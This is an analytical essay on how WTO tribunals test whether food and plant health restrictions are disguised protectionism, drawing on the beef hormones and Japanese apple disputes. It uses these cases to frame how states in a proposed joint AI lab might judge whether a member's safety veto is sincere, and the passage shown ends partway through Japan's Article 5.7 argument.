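# Safety claims as disguised protectionism: WTO food and plant health disputes and the test of a safety veto in a joint AI lab

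## The trade rules on safety measures, and the question for a joint AI lab

Governments restrict imports of food, animals and plants to protect human, animal and plant life and health from diseases, pests and contaminants. Trade lawyers call any rule with this purpose a sanitary or phytosanitary (SPS) measure. Examples include quarantine periods, limits on pesticide residues and outright bans. The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), usually called the SPS Agreement, has governed its members' use of these measures since 1 January 1995. It lets a government choose how much safety it wants but requires scientific grounds for its barriers.

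The health exception in Article XX(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in force since 1948, already permitted measures necessary to protect life or health so long as they were not a disguised restriction on trade, meaning a trade barrier presented as a safety measure. But a government only needed that exception if its measure discriminated, and a rule can treat foreign and domestic goods identically and still shield local producers. For example, a ban on a farming method that no local farmer uses costs local farmers nothing. *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Prévost, 2003), a training module for the UN's trade and development body, explains that negotiators saw this gap during the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that produced the WTO. They were also negotiating an agreement to open up farm trade, and they worried that governments would use health rules to undo their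 concessions.

### Why a safety claim makes good cover

In a May 1998 introduction to the treaty, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), the WTO Secretariat wrote that producers press governments to go beyond what health requires. It added that a restriction with no real health purpose can be a very effective protectionist device and, "because of its technical complexity, a particularly ...". The Secretariat expected the pressure to grow as other trade barriers came down. Jensen (2002), in *Reviewing the SPS Agreement*, described the same concern that technical measures may be replacing tariffs as tariffs fall.

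A quarantine rule is harder to judge than a tariff, which is a number in a published schedule that an exporter can easily check against what a government promised. Judging a quarantine rule requires knowing whether a particular insect survives in a particular fruit at a particular temperature, and whether the importing country's climate would let it breed. The exporting country has to hire people who can answer such questions, and then persuade a tribunal of trade lawyers that they are right. The process can take many years. Europe adopted its restrictions on beef hormones in the early 1980s, as the Farm Foundation (2019) recounts, and the United States asked for a WTO panel on them only in 1996, after an earlier challenge under the old GATT rules.

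Domestic politics also favors safety bans over tariffs. A minister who raises a tariff has to defend higher food prices. A minister who bans a suspect import can claim to be protecting children, and the foreign exporters who bear much of the cost do not vote in that country. Some ministers who make this claim are telling the truth, which makes it more believable when others use it to justify protectionism.

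### What the SPS Agreement requires

Article 2.1 gives every member the right to take SPS measures, and each member sets its own appropriate level of protection, the treaty's term for the degree of safety a government chooses. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, accepted in 1998 that this level may be zero risk, in a dispute over Australia's restrictions on Canadian salmon. An exporting country therefore cannot win by arguing that the importer is too cautious, and must challenge the measure on other grounds.

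A challenge to a safety measure usually starts with the evidence. Under Article 2.2, a government may apply a measure "only to the extent necessary" to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". The treaty does not define "sufficient". In a 1999 ruling on Japanese testing rules for fruit, which Prévost quotes, the Appellate Body held that there must be a "rational or objective relationship" between the measure and the evidence, and that tribunals should decide whether there is one case by case, considering the quality and quantity of the science.

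Article 5.1 makes the demand more concrete by requiring the measure to be based on a risk assessment, a scientific evaluation of the specific risk, "as appropriate to the circumstances". The government can use an assessment from another country or an international body instead of doing its own, provided that the assessment fits the conditions the government faces.

Annex A(4) defines risk assessment in two ways, and the definition for pests and diseases is more demanding than the one for food and animal feed. For pests and diseases, the assessor must evaluate the "likelihood" that the pest or disease will enter the importing country, establish itself or spread there, given the SPS measures that the government might apply. The assessor must also evaluate the biological and economic consequences. For food and animal feed, the assessor must evaluate "the potential for adverse effects on human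 or animal health" from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms.

In the salmon dispute, the Appellate Body read "likelihood" as probability, so showing that a fish disease could conceivably arrive is not enough. The assessment has to name the diseases the government fears and the damage they could do, evaluate how probable their arrival and spread are, and then evaluate that probability under the measures the government might adopt. The test for food risks, "potential", is a lower bar, and the assessor need not weigh economic consequences. Prévost thinks the drafters probably wanted a lighter test where human health is at stake. Under both definitions, the assessor may express the risk in words instead of figures. The risk can be of any size but must be identifiable, and the doubt that remains because science can never rule out every conceivable harm does not count.

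Tribunals presume that a measure is lawful if it conforms to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which covers food safety, or of its counterparts for animal and plant health. Under Article 3.3, a government may go beyond those standards if it has "a scientific justification" or has chosen a higher level of protection. In EC–Hormones, the dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body decided that both grounds require a risk assessment, even though the wording suggests that they are separate.

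Other provisions concern how a government treats comparable cases. Article 2.3 prohibits measures that "arbitrarily or unjustifiably discriminate" between countries where similar conditions prevail, including the regulating country itself. It also prohibits applying a measure as "a disguised restriction on international trade". Article 5.5 applies the same idea to levels of protection. A government that insists on near-total safety for one product but tolerates a similar danger in another breaches Article 5.5 only if the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable and results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Inconsistency alone is lawful, since governments deal with risks as they come up, over decades, and nobody expects the results to be perfectly consistent.

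Under Article 5.6, a measure also may not be "more trade-restrictive than required" to reach the government's chosen level of protection. A footnote requires a complainant to show that another measure is reasonably available, both technically and economically, that it achieves the importing government's chosen level of protection, and that it is significantly less restrictive to trade. If inspection and cold storage would keep a moth out as reliably as a ban, at a cost the importing country can bear, the ban is unlawful, but it may stand if they would be slightly less effective.

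Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a provisional measure, meaning a temporary restriction, if it meets four conditions: there must be too little scientific evidence to assess the risk, the measure must be based on "available pertinent information", the government must seek the missing information, and it must review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The treaty sets no deadline for this review. The Appellate Body has held that the reasonable period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get, so a provisional measure can lawfully last for years where the science is slow. This rule is sensible when a government is honestly being cautious, but it also appeals to a government that wants the question to stay open.

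A government can also block trade by delaying a decision on an application. Annex C, reprinted in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018), requires officials to begin and complete inspection and approval procedures "without undue delay" and to treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products. Officials must also publish or communicate the expected processing time and, when an applicant asks, report what stage the procedure has reached and explain any delay.

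### How a dispute runs

Most disagreements over SPS measures never reach a tribunal. An exporting country can raise a specific trade concern, an objection to another member's measure, in the WTO committee that oversees the treaty. Prévost cites Jensen's count of around 120 issues raised there in the early years. Over roughly the same period, members lodged 21 formal complaints, and only three disputes went through both a panel report and an appeal.

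A formal dispute begins with a request for consultations. If talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, an ad hoc tribunal, normally of three people, that hears the case first. Panellists are mostly diplomats and trade lawyers, so Article 11.2 directs them to seek advice from scientific experts, whom they choose in consultation with both sides. The standard of review sets how closely the panel may re-examine the government's scientific judgment. The panel must make an "objective assessment" of the facts without simply deferring to the government or redoing its work, a standard that leaves much open to dispute.

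Either side may then appeal on points of law, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can still file an appeal and so keep the panel's report from taking legal effect. Some WTO members have agreed among themselves to use arbitration instead.

When a ruling does take effect, the losing government gets a reasonable period to change its measure. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, a compliance panel reviews the new measure. If the measure still falls short, the complainant may retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods up to a value that an arbitrator can check. The remedies apply only to the future, so exporters get no compensation for sales lost while the case went on. A government can therefore benefit from an unlawful barrier even if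 it expects to lose.

The SPS Agreement puts the burden of proof on the complainant, whereas the old GATT exception required the government that had imposed a discriminatory health measure to justify it. The complainant must first make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody answers it, and the defending government must then rebut it. In the Japanese fruit dispute, the United States objected that it could not possibly prove that no study anywhere supported Japan's testing rules for apricots, pears, plums and quinces. The Appellate Body replied that the United States only had to raise a presumption that there were none. It could have asked Japan for its reasons under Article 5.8, and Japan's failure to produce any studies would then have been a strong indication that none existed. This right to ask is useful because the government making a safety claim should know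 the basis for it.

The complainant never has to prove a motive. A tribunal must first decide whether something is an SPS measure, which depends on its purpose, but Prévost argues that tribunals should infer even this purpose from the measure's wording, design and effect. If they looked for the government's private intent, a government could escape the treaty by denying that health was its aim.

### Sincere, mistaken, mixed and pretextual measures

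A safety measure can rest on poor evidence or have an improper motive, and the two faults are easy to confuse. Marceau and Trachtman (2014), in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation*, concede that it can be hard to tell a protectionist measure from one that restricts trade incidentally. In a hypothetical case, a country bans imported queen bees, and its agriculture ministry says that they carry a parasitic mite.

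The ban may be sincere and well founded. The mite is absent from the country, it survives the journey, and the ministry's vets have worked out how likely it is to spread. A ban can be well founded without the agreement of most scientists. In EC–Hormones the Appellate Body accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources.

Or the ban may be sincere but badly founded. The vets are worried, but the study they rely on was about a different mite. Their ministry has made an honest mistake and may well lose a dispute over it.

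Mixed-motive bans are probably common, though nobody can count them. For example, the vets fear the mite, domestic bee breeders have lobbied for years, and the minister wants to please both. One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the ministry would have imposed the same ban without pressure from the breeders. The Secretariat's 1998 introduction, as reprinted by Weiler and colleagues, implies that all such bans break the treaty, since it says governments must apply SPS measures only to protect health. But the Secretariat warned that its introduction was not a legal interpretation, and the treaty itself has no such clause, so a mixed-motive measure that satisfies every article is lawful.

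The last possibility is a pretext, where the government gives safety as its reason but made the decision for another one. The minister wants to protect the breeders and tells the vets to find a justification. If they find none, the ban will look much like an honest mistake. But the mite may really be dangerous, and then the ban would satisfy the rules on evidence because it rests on sound science, even though it is a pretext.

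### The same question inside a joint AI lab

The problem could recur in a joint AI lab, even though no imports would be involved. Such a lab is a proposed organisation in which several states would together develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It would presumably have a safety authority, a body inside the lab that can stop or delay work on safety grounds. A safety veto here means a decision by the safety authority or a member state to block work on stated safety grounds.

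A member state might cast such a veto because it believes the next training run is dangerous. It might also do so because a rival member stands to gain most from the run, or to bargain for something else, such as a larger share of the lab's computing power. The stated reason could be the same in every case. The other members would need to work out the real motive without leading everyone to expect an accusation of bad faith for raising a safety concern. Three decades of food and plant health disputes show what governments have tried to use as proof.

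## Evidence from the risk assessment: the hormone-treated beef cases

A government that bans a food on health grounds should be able to point to a study of the danger. If it cannot, its trading partners have some reason to doubt its explanation. The Appellate Body first ruled on this kind of evidence in EC–Hormones, a dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. Europe lost in 1998 because it had no suitable risk assessment. It then commissioned new research and kept the ban, and a second case ended in 2008 without a decision on whether the new assessment was good enough.

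### The ban and the complaints

Many cattle farmers in the United States and Canada use hormones to make their animals grow faster. The dispute concerned six of these hormones. Three occur naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA).

The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) gives the history of the ban. In July 1981 European ministers banned giving hormones to livestock and selling meat from treated animals, whether local or imported. Member states could still permit five of the six hormones in dispute for growth promotion until scientists had examined the effects. The ministers ended that exception in 1988, although vets could still use the natural hormones for treatment and breeding. The ban also applied to European farmers, so its terms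 treated domestic and foreign producers alike.

The United States and Canada brought separate complaints in 1996. The same three panellists heard both and ruled against Europe in August 1997. The Appellate Body later reversed their finding of inconsistent treatment under Article 5.5 but agreed that Europe lacked the risk assessment that Article 5.1 requires to support the ban.

### Why Europe's evidence fell short

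A food risk assessment must evaluate the potential for harm from the substance in the food. The Appellate Body added that the results must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning that they reasonably support it. Europe therefore needed evidence that hormone residues in beef from treated cattle might harm people who ate it.

Europe defended its ban with a 1982 report by its own advisers and two reports by the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), the scientists whose evaluations Codex uses to set international standards. It also relied on 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), papers from a 1995 conference, and articles and opinions by individual scientists. The panel accepted that the 1982 report and the JECFA reports were proper risk assessments, but the scientists who wrote them had concluded that the hormones were safe for growth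 promotion if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

The IARC monographs were more helpful because they showed that the hormones could cause cancer. However, they covered the hormones in general and did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated for growth, so regulators could not use them to determine the effect of trace amounts in meat. The WTO Appellate Body called these studies relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand". The panel's experts had also pointed out that JECFA had already taken IARC's data into account.

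One scientist advising the panel, Dr Lucier, did estimate the specific risk at a meeting in February 1997. He said that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. He attributed perhaps several thousand of these cases to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, meat and plants. He expected one of the 110,000 cases to come from eating meat with oestrogens that farmers had used, as prescribed, to promote growth.

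The panel misread Dr Lucier and attributed the one case to all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he had meant only the small part that farmers add. The Appellate Body corrected the mistake but still found his estimate insufficient, because he had not based it on his own research into residues in treated meat. His opinion alone could not outweigh the studies that had examined those residues and found them safe.

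The Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that, if he was right, up to 371 of the European Union's then 371 million inhabitants would get cancer. This figure is probably too high, because it applies a rate for women to men as well. Few governments would call a few hundred cancers trivial, and the Appellate Body did not. It objected to the quality of the evidence, and the same objection would have applied to a larger estimate.

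The ban on the hormone MGA failed because the panel had almost no evidence about it. Europe argued that MGA mimics progesterone, so research on progesterone and its relatives should count. The Appellate Body replied that no study before the panel showed how closely the two substances are related, or what MGA residues do to people who eat them. The United States and Canada, which had challenged the ban, had approved MGA and told the panel that they had assessed it, but they declined to hand over the studies because the data were proprietary and confidential. The lack of a risk assessment is weaker evidence of a pretext when the other side controls the information needed to write one.

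Europe's best argument was that farmers might misuse the hormones. The scientists who had called the hormones safe assumed good veterinary practice, which includes giving approved doses and waiting long enough before slaughter. At the appeal hearing, the United States and Canada accepted that the meat may or may not be safe if farmers ignore these rules. The panel had refused to consider misuse because it considered enforcement a matter of "risk management", not science. The Appellate Body rejected this distinction because the treaty does not mention risk management, and held that assessors may take misuse into account.

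But Europe had only argued that misuse was dangerous, without assessing the danger. A committee of the European Parliament had investigated the meat trade in the 1980s, but Europe did not give the panel the studies behind the committee's conclusions. One paper at the 1995 conference offered a theoretical framework for analysing misuse and weak controls, but did not investigate what was happening at Europe's borders or in the exporting countries. The Appellate Body thought the paper was at best the beginning of an assessment, and upheld the ruling that the ban broke Article 5.1.

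### What the ruling allowed governments

Europe lost, but the WTO Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning and set a more lenient test than the panel had. The panel had described the assessor's task as evaluating the "potential or probability" of harm. The Appellate Body objected to "probability" because the word would have added a quantitative requirement to the lighter test for food risks.

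A government that relies on a minority scientific view can use a risk assessment that sets out both mainstream and dissenting views. Disagreement among qualified scientists who have studied the question may itself be a sign of uncertainty. The Appellate Body was especially willing to accept reliance on a minority view where the danger seemed imminent and could kill people. The assessor can also consider risks outside the laboratory, "in the real world where people live and work and die".

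Europe also argued that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before they have proof of harm, had become part of general international law. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had, and held that either way the principle could not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. But it told panels to bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with caution when the harm would be irreversible.

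These rules protect a government that is sincerely worried about a poorly understood danger. But a government using safety as a pretext can also learn from them that it needs a qualified scientist who has studied the particular risk and is willing to dissent. Finding one may not be very difficult in a large field, though Europe apparently could not in 1998, when its sources either addressed the wrong risk or found the hormones safe.

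Europe also wanted tribunals to defer to any reasonable scientific judgment by a government. The Appellate Body refused and kept to the "objective assessment" standard, which gave panels little guidance on how closely to examine the science.

### Justifications written after the decision

The panel had read Article 5.1 as containing a minimum procedural requirement, under which a government had to show that it actually took a risk assessment into account when it adopted the measure, or at least while it kept the measure in force. Europe could not show this. The preambles to its directives mentioned none of the studies its lawyers later relied on.

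The WTO Appellate Body found no basis for this requirement in the treaty. It read "based on" as describing an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, which a tribunal can observe at any time, regardless of what particular officials had read or believed. It also noted that governments had adopted most of their existing SPS measures before the treaty came into force. If panels required proof that officials had considered a study at the time, they might have to disregard sound evidence that a food was dangerous. Governments write the preambles to their measures to satisfy domestic law, so a preamble's failure to mention an assessment proved nothing.

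This makes sense if the aim is to decide whether a restriction protects health, since a food can be dangerous even if a minister banned it for the wrong reason. But it makes a risk assessment much less useful as evidence of motive. Suppose a minister bans a product to please local producers and asks for a supporting study three years later. If the study is competent and deals with the right risk, the ban satisfies Article 5.1, and the tribunal need not ask why the minister acted before seeing it. A minister who read the same study first and banned the product because of it would get the same result.

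The panel had treated the lack of a record as a breach in itself, and the Appellate Body responded by giving the record no weight under Article 5.1. It could have taken a middle course by telling panels to examine a late assessment more closely than an early one. That would have let panels consider sound evidence even if it came late, while giving governments a reason to do the science before they act.

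A justification that comes late still has to be good, and producing one can take years. Europe began that work after the 1998 ruling.

### How a panel should review an assessment

Europe launched 17 studies of the hormones. Its scientific committee on veterinary measures and public health published an opinion in April 1999 and reviewed it in 2000 and 2002 as new information came in. The committee concluded that oestradiol-17β could damage DNA and so might start tumours as well as help them grow. It could not identify a safe level of intake, and it was particularly concerned about children before puberty, whose bodies produce less of the hormone than scientists had thought. For the other five hormones, it considered the data too limited to complete a risk assessment.

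In 2003 Europe adopted a new directive that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol and provisionally banned, under Article 5.7, meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones. This was plainly an after-the-fact justification, because Europe had already restricted these hormones for two decades, but the 1998 ruling had invited Europe to provide one.

The United States and Canada had been charging extra tariffs on European goods since 1999 in retaliation for the ban, and they refused to lift them. Europe brought a case against the tariffs, and in March 2008 a panel ruled that the two governments should have gone back to the WTO before continuing to retaliate, and that Europe's new bans still did not meet the treaty's requirements. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) reversed both findings that October. Europe had argued that tribunals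 should presume it had complied in good faith. The Appellate Body was prepared to presume good faith, but said this did not show whether the new directive met the treaty's requirements.

It also described, in far more detail than in 1998, how a panel should review a government's science. The panel should first identify the scientific basis for the measure. It should then check that this science comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate, even if most scientists disagree with it. Next, it should check that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence supports the conclusions. Finally, it should decide whether those conclusions sufficiently warrant the measure. Scientists can advise the panel at each step, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

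The panel had instead consulted six scientists individually, summarised their answers at length, and followed the majority or whichever opinion it found most specific and best argued. The WTO Appellate Body objected that the panel had left some of the answers unexplained. Dr Cogliano had said that neither side had demonstrated its assumption about safe levels. Europe assumed that there was no safe level, while the United States and Canada assumed that there was one and that residues in meat fell below it. Dr Guttenplan thought that Europe had done "a thorough job" of identifying possible harms, but said there was only weak evidence that they occur. He said there were basically no studies comparing people who eat treated beef with similar people who eat untreated beef.

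Three of the experts, including Dr Guttenplan, had agreed that residues of oestradiol posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body said that the panel and its experts were there to review Europe's assessment, not to decide for themselves whether the residues posed a risk. An assessment can pass even if most of the experts would have reached the opposite conclusion.

The Appellate Body kept its 1998 rule that an assessment must address the specific risk, but applied it more leniently. Europe had to show that residues in treated beef could contribute to harm, but it did not have to separate their effect from that of oestrogens from other sources or test the hormone on people.

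A panel that follows these steps can catch a government that relies on disreputable science, draws conclusions its evidence does not support, or bans far more than its assessment justifies. It will miss a government that decided on the ban for other reasons and then paid competent scientists to write a respectable assessment.

### Experts who judge a challenge to their own work

Two of the scientists who advised the panel, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had helped write the evaluations that Europe was disputing. Dr Boisseau belonged to JECFA from 1987 to 2002 and chaired its 1999 session. Dr Boobis belonged to it from 1997 to 2006 and was a joint rapporteur in 1999. Between them they had taken part in JECFA's work on all six hormones. Europe argued that this work relied on outdated data and that its method did not suit hormones, which can have large effects at tiny doses. The panel nevertheless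 asked both men whether Europe's own assessment showed a potential for harm. Both said it did not, and the panel relied on their answers.

The panel gave several reasons for keeping the experts. The experts knew the JECFA reports well, and JECFA reached its conclusions by consensus, so the reports were not their personal work. Scientists are also used to peer review, in which they assess studies that go beyond or contradict their own. Europe replied that journals do not send a paper to reviewers whose theories it contests.

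The WTO Appellate Body sided with Europe, concluding that there were justifiable doubts about the independence of both experts and that the panel had denied Europe a fair process. It accepted that both men were highly qualified and saw nothing wrong with an expert holding strong views. But it reasoned that a scientist who has joined in a consensus will naturally identify with it, especially after leading the discussion. Dr Boisseau's answers illustrated the problem, because he had judged Europe's assessment against JECFA's safe intake limits when the assessment's premise was that those limits were wrong.

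The Appellate Body did not accept all of Europe's objections. Dr Boobis had received money from pharmaceutical companies, but Europe had not shown that these companies had links to makers of the hormones or other veterinary drugs. Dr Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that the three natural hormones were not dangerous, but he was talking about their medical use. The Appellate Body did criticise his disclosure statement, which said he had no conflict of interest because he had worked as a civil servant. An expert should disclose the facts and let the panel decide whether they amount to a conflict, although his CV had supplied the missing facts.

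This rule can exclude the people who know most about a danger. In a narrow field, they are often the people who wrote the standard assessment of it, and a government can disqualify them by challenging that assessment. The Appellate Body acknowledged that panels have trouble finding suitable experts but held that this difficulty could not excuse an unfair process.

### Criticism of the standard of review

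The 2008 ruling gave governments more discretion than the panel had allowed. The National Agricultural Law Center describes the ruling as a compromise that permits more variation between countries but still subjects their measures to rigorous scientific review.

Peel (2012), in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)*, considers the 2008 ruling together with a 2010 decision on Australia's restrictions on apples from New Zealand. She argues that the case law provides no strong principle to justify the standard of review that tribunals apply. Drawing on social science research into the limits of risk assessment, she proposes that the standard should vary with the kind of risk. Presumably a panel would then closely examine a government's assessment of a well-understood poison, and allow more latitude where the science is unsettled and the public is divided.

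Peel's earlier paper, *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, complained that WTO tribunals treat science as a neutral yardstick and so use it to settle questions that are really about values. Dr Cogliano's evidence supports her. If neither side can show whether a safe level exists, assuming that there is none is partly a choice about how cautious to be, which laboratory work cannot settle.

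However, her proposal would make pretexts harder to expose. A false safety claim is hardest to disprove when the evidence is thin and people disagree about how much risk to accept, and she would presumably have tribunals be more lenient in those cases. A government using safety as a pretext would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that its case was one of them.

### Retaliation, the beef quota and the ban today

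The Appellate Body did not decide whether the 2003 ban on oestradiol was lawful. It said the panel had made too many mistakes, and the facts were too contested, for it to complete the analysis itself. It told the parties to take their disagreement to a compliance panel. In the meantime, the United States and Canada could continue retaliating, within the annual limits that WTO arbitrators had set in 1999: US$116.8 million of trade for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada.

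The governments settled instead. In 2009 Europe agreed to open a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones, starting at 20,000 tonnes a year, and the United States agreed to scale back its tariffs and later suspend them. Canada reached a similar agreement in 2011. Other countries could also use the quota, and their exporters took a growing share of it, so in 2016 the United States threatened to bring the tariffs back. In a 2019 agreement, Europe reserved 35,000 of the quota's 45,000 tonnes for American beef, with the American share phased in over seven years from 2020.

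The settlement is weak evidence that Europe wanted the ban to do more than protect its farmers, because duty-free beef competes with theirs whether or not it contains added hormones. But the quota is small compared with a European market of several million tonnes a year, so it did not cost those farmers much.

Neither agreement changed the ban, which appears to still be in force in 2026, 45 years after the first directive. American farmers who want to sell beef in Europe have to raise the cattle without growth hormones, and no WTO ruling has settled whether Europe's revised risk assessment justifies that requirement.

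## Evidence from the gap between a restriction and the science: Japan's apple rules

Europe lost the first hormones case because its studies did not address the risk it claimed to fear. In the dispute over American apples, scientists had studied the risk at length, and Japan lost because they thought it was far too small to justify Japan's rules.

The United States never argued that Japan was protecting its own growers. It cited the treaty's provisions on discrimination and inconsistency, Articles 2.3 and 5.5, in its request for a panel but did not pursue them. The dispute therefore concerned only the gap between Japan's rules and the science.

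### Fire blight and Japan's ten requirements

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apples, pears, quinces, loquats and several garden plants. It withers flowers and shoots and makes leaves look scorched. Infected fruit oozes bacteria. Wind, rain, insects and birds carry the bacteria to open flowers, where they multiply and enter the plant. The disease was first reported in New York State in 1793. It had reached New Zealand by 1919, Great Britain by 1957 and Egypt by 1964, and nobody has established how it crossed the oceans. Japan said it was free of fire blight, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the dispute.

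Japan had let in some American apples since 1994, under conditions it had developed from American proposals. Japan argued that the United States therefore had little basis for objecting to those conditions. The United States replied that it had accepted them only because the alternative was a complete ban.

The WTO panel report *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003) treats these conditions as one measure with ten requirements. The apples had to come from designated orchards in Washington or Oregon that were free of fire blight and had no other plants that could catch it. Each orchard needed a 500-metre buffer zone, and one diseased tree in that zone disqualified the whole orchard. Officials had to inspect the orchard and the zone at least three times a year (at blossom, when the fruit was small, and at harvest) and again after any strong storm. Growers and packers had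 to treat the apples, the harvesting containers and the packing facility with chlorine, and keep fruit for Japan apart from other fruit. American officials then had to certify the apples, and Japanese officials had to confirm the certification and inspect the packing facilities.

### How an apple could start an outbreak

Bacteria on an apple imported into Japan do no harm unless they reach a living plant. The WTO panel therefore set out the pathway, the series of events that would have to happen for an imported apple to start an outbreak. It asked four plant disease experts (Dr Geider, Dr Hale, Dr Hayward and Dr Smith) about each event.

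First, the apple would have to carry the bacteria when it was picked. American exporters normally ship only ripe fruit with no signs of disease, which the panel called "mature, symptomless" apples. The experts thought such apples were very unlikely to be infected, because a diseased young apple does not grow into a healthy-looking ripe one. Japan replied that bacteria could live inside a ripe apple without causing symptoms. Its main evidence was a 1990 study by van der Zwet and others, but the study did not record how ripe the apples were or whether they had symptoms, and it seemed to mix experiments from different places. Japan also cited a 1998 paper, but it only repeated the 1990 result.

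The experts accepted that bacteria could be present on the skin of a ripe apple or in the calyx, the flower remains opposite the stalk, but considered this very rare, even in badly diseased orchards. A 1988 study that Japan relied on found bacteria on healthy-looking apples, but Dr Hayward pointed out that the study's apple trees grew among heavily infected pear trees. Commercial growers apparently do not mix the two crops.

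The bacteria would then have to survive packing, cold storage and the voyage. The experts thought a few in the calyx might survive, although cool, humid storage reduces their numbers. Japan also suggested that dirty crates could carry the disease, but the evidence indicated that the bacteria were unlikely to survive on them.

Someone in Japan would next have to throw the apple away near a plant that could catch fire blight. The bacteria would have to survive in the rotting fruit, where they compete poorly with the other microbes that break it down. Finally, something would have to carry them to the plant. Rain splash and bees can spread fire blight over short distances, but the experts said this mostly happens between flowers. Nobody had shown that birds could carry the bacteria from an apple. Researchers had tried to reproduce the process with discarded apples and saw no contamination, and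 Dr Hale reported that large-scale attempts to cause infection from contaminated fruit had all failed.

All four experts said there was no evidence that a ripe apple had ever brought fire blight into a new area, and they called the likelihood "negligible". Dr Hayward said scientists normally use this word for a probability between zero and one in a million. Dr Smith saw no need to suspect apples, since infected planting material was a much more likely source. Dr Geider thought Japan's greatest risk came from travellers who brought in contaminated plants or fruit.

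The experts were more cautious when they gave practical advice. They recommended against exporting apples from severely diseased orchards, and none was comfortable with Japan dropping all its controls at once. The United States argued that the experts were only acknowledging the theoretical doubt that science can never remove. The panel disagreed and accepted that the risk was slight but real.

### From a small risk to a disproportionate rule

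Under Article 2.2, the WTO panel had to decide whether Japan's rules had a rational relationship to the evidence. It reasoned that ten cumulative requirements looked disproportionate to a negligible risk. It then examined the two that seemed hardest to justify, the buffer zone and the three inspections, and held that the whole measure would fail if any one element lacked support.

Japan had taken its 500-metre figure from European studies on eradicating fire blight where it already existed. The panel doubted that a distance chosen for that purpose was relevant to keeping exported fruit clean. Japan's other evidence was for shorter distances. One study found that the bacteria spread 250 metres in humid weather, and the United States itself required a 400-metre zone against citrus canker, which the experts said spreads differently.

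Dr Smith also explained why a buffer zone would do little to protect apples. Bacteria from outside would first have to establish the disease in the orchard and then spread to the fruit, which could not happen before the following season even in the best conditions for the disease. Other researchers had tested 30,900 ripe, healthy-looking apples that grew up to 300 metres from a source of fire blight, some on trees right beside it. None of the apples in cold storage developed symptoms, and the researchers found no fire blight bacteria in those they sliced open.

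All the experts said that three inspections a year were more than needed to detect significant fire blight. The panel concluded that the measure was "clearly disproportionate" to the risk.

Japan appealed, arguing that a government should have some discretion in weighing scientific evidence and that the panel had simply preferred the experts' view to Japan's. In the WTO's *Japan* appeal report (November 2003), the Appellate Body rejected this argument and upheld the panel's finding. It added that breaking a risk into steps and comparing it with the measure was only one possible method, and that other cases might call for different ones.

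Testing each requirement separately helps detect a pretext because a government can defend a general fear of disease more easily than a specific rule, such as a 500-meter buffer zone. But officials also add precautions out of habit or to avoid blame, and they gain little by removing them, so an unexplained requirement is only weak evidence of a hidden motive.

### Diseased apples shipped by mistake

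Nobody disputed that unripe apples can catch fire blight. Japan's best argument was that American growers or packers might let some through for export, either by accident or by deliberately breaking the rules. It pointed to a shipment from Washington State to Taiwan in November 2002 that contained larvae of the codling moth, a fruit pest.

The United States tried to limit the dispute to the healthy, ripe apples it meant to export. It said that people and machines checked the fruit several times, and that Japan's requirements would not stop mistaken shipments anyway. The WTO panel refused to limit the case. Dr Smith had told it that plant inspections are rarely completely effective, so some infected fruit could pass. The panel held that Japan could legitimately consider such mistakes, and that an infected apple could carry live bacteria through storage and shipping.

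Even so, Japan had not shown that the bacteria would then spread from the apple to a plant. The panel found Japan's evidence for this last step circumstantial or unconvincing.

On appeal, Japan argued that the United States had to prove that infected apples were safe, which it had not tried to do. The WTO Appellate Body replied that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The United States had to make a case only about the apples it normally exported, and Japan had to support its own claims about the others. There was no evidence that an unripe or damaged American apple had ever reached Japan by mistake, and the larvae in Taiwan did not show that one had.

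As with Europe's argument about misused hormones, the tribunal accepted the concern but wanted the government to assess it. That demand is reasonable for apples, because exporters ship them every year and there is a record of past mistakes, but it would be much harder to meet for an accident that has never happened.

### Uncertainty and insufficient evidence

Japan had a fallback argument under Article 5.7, the provision on temporary measures. It said that if its evidence was not good enough to justify its apple rules permanently, then the evidence was insufficient and the rules could stand for the time being.

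The WTO panel replied that these were separate questions. A government may lack evidence for its position because nobody has studied the danger, or because many people have studied it and found little risk. There were about 200 years of research and practical experience with fire blight, and the experts had grown more confident in the results as DNA-based methods improved.

Japan then distinguished between "new uncertainty", which arises when scientists first identify a risk, and "unresolved uncertainty", which persists despite extensive research. It wanted Article 5.7 to cover both, and it placed fire blight in the second group because scientists still could not fully explain how the disease spreads.

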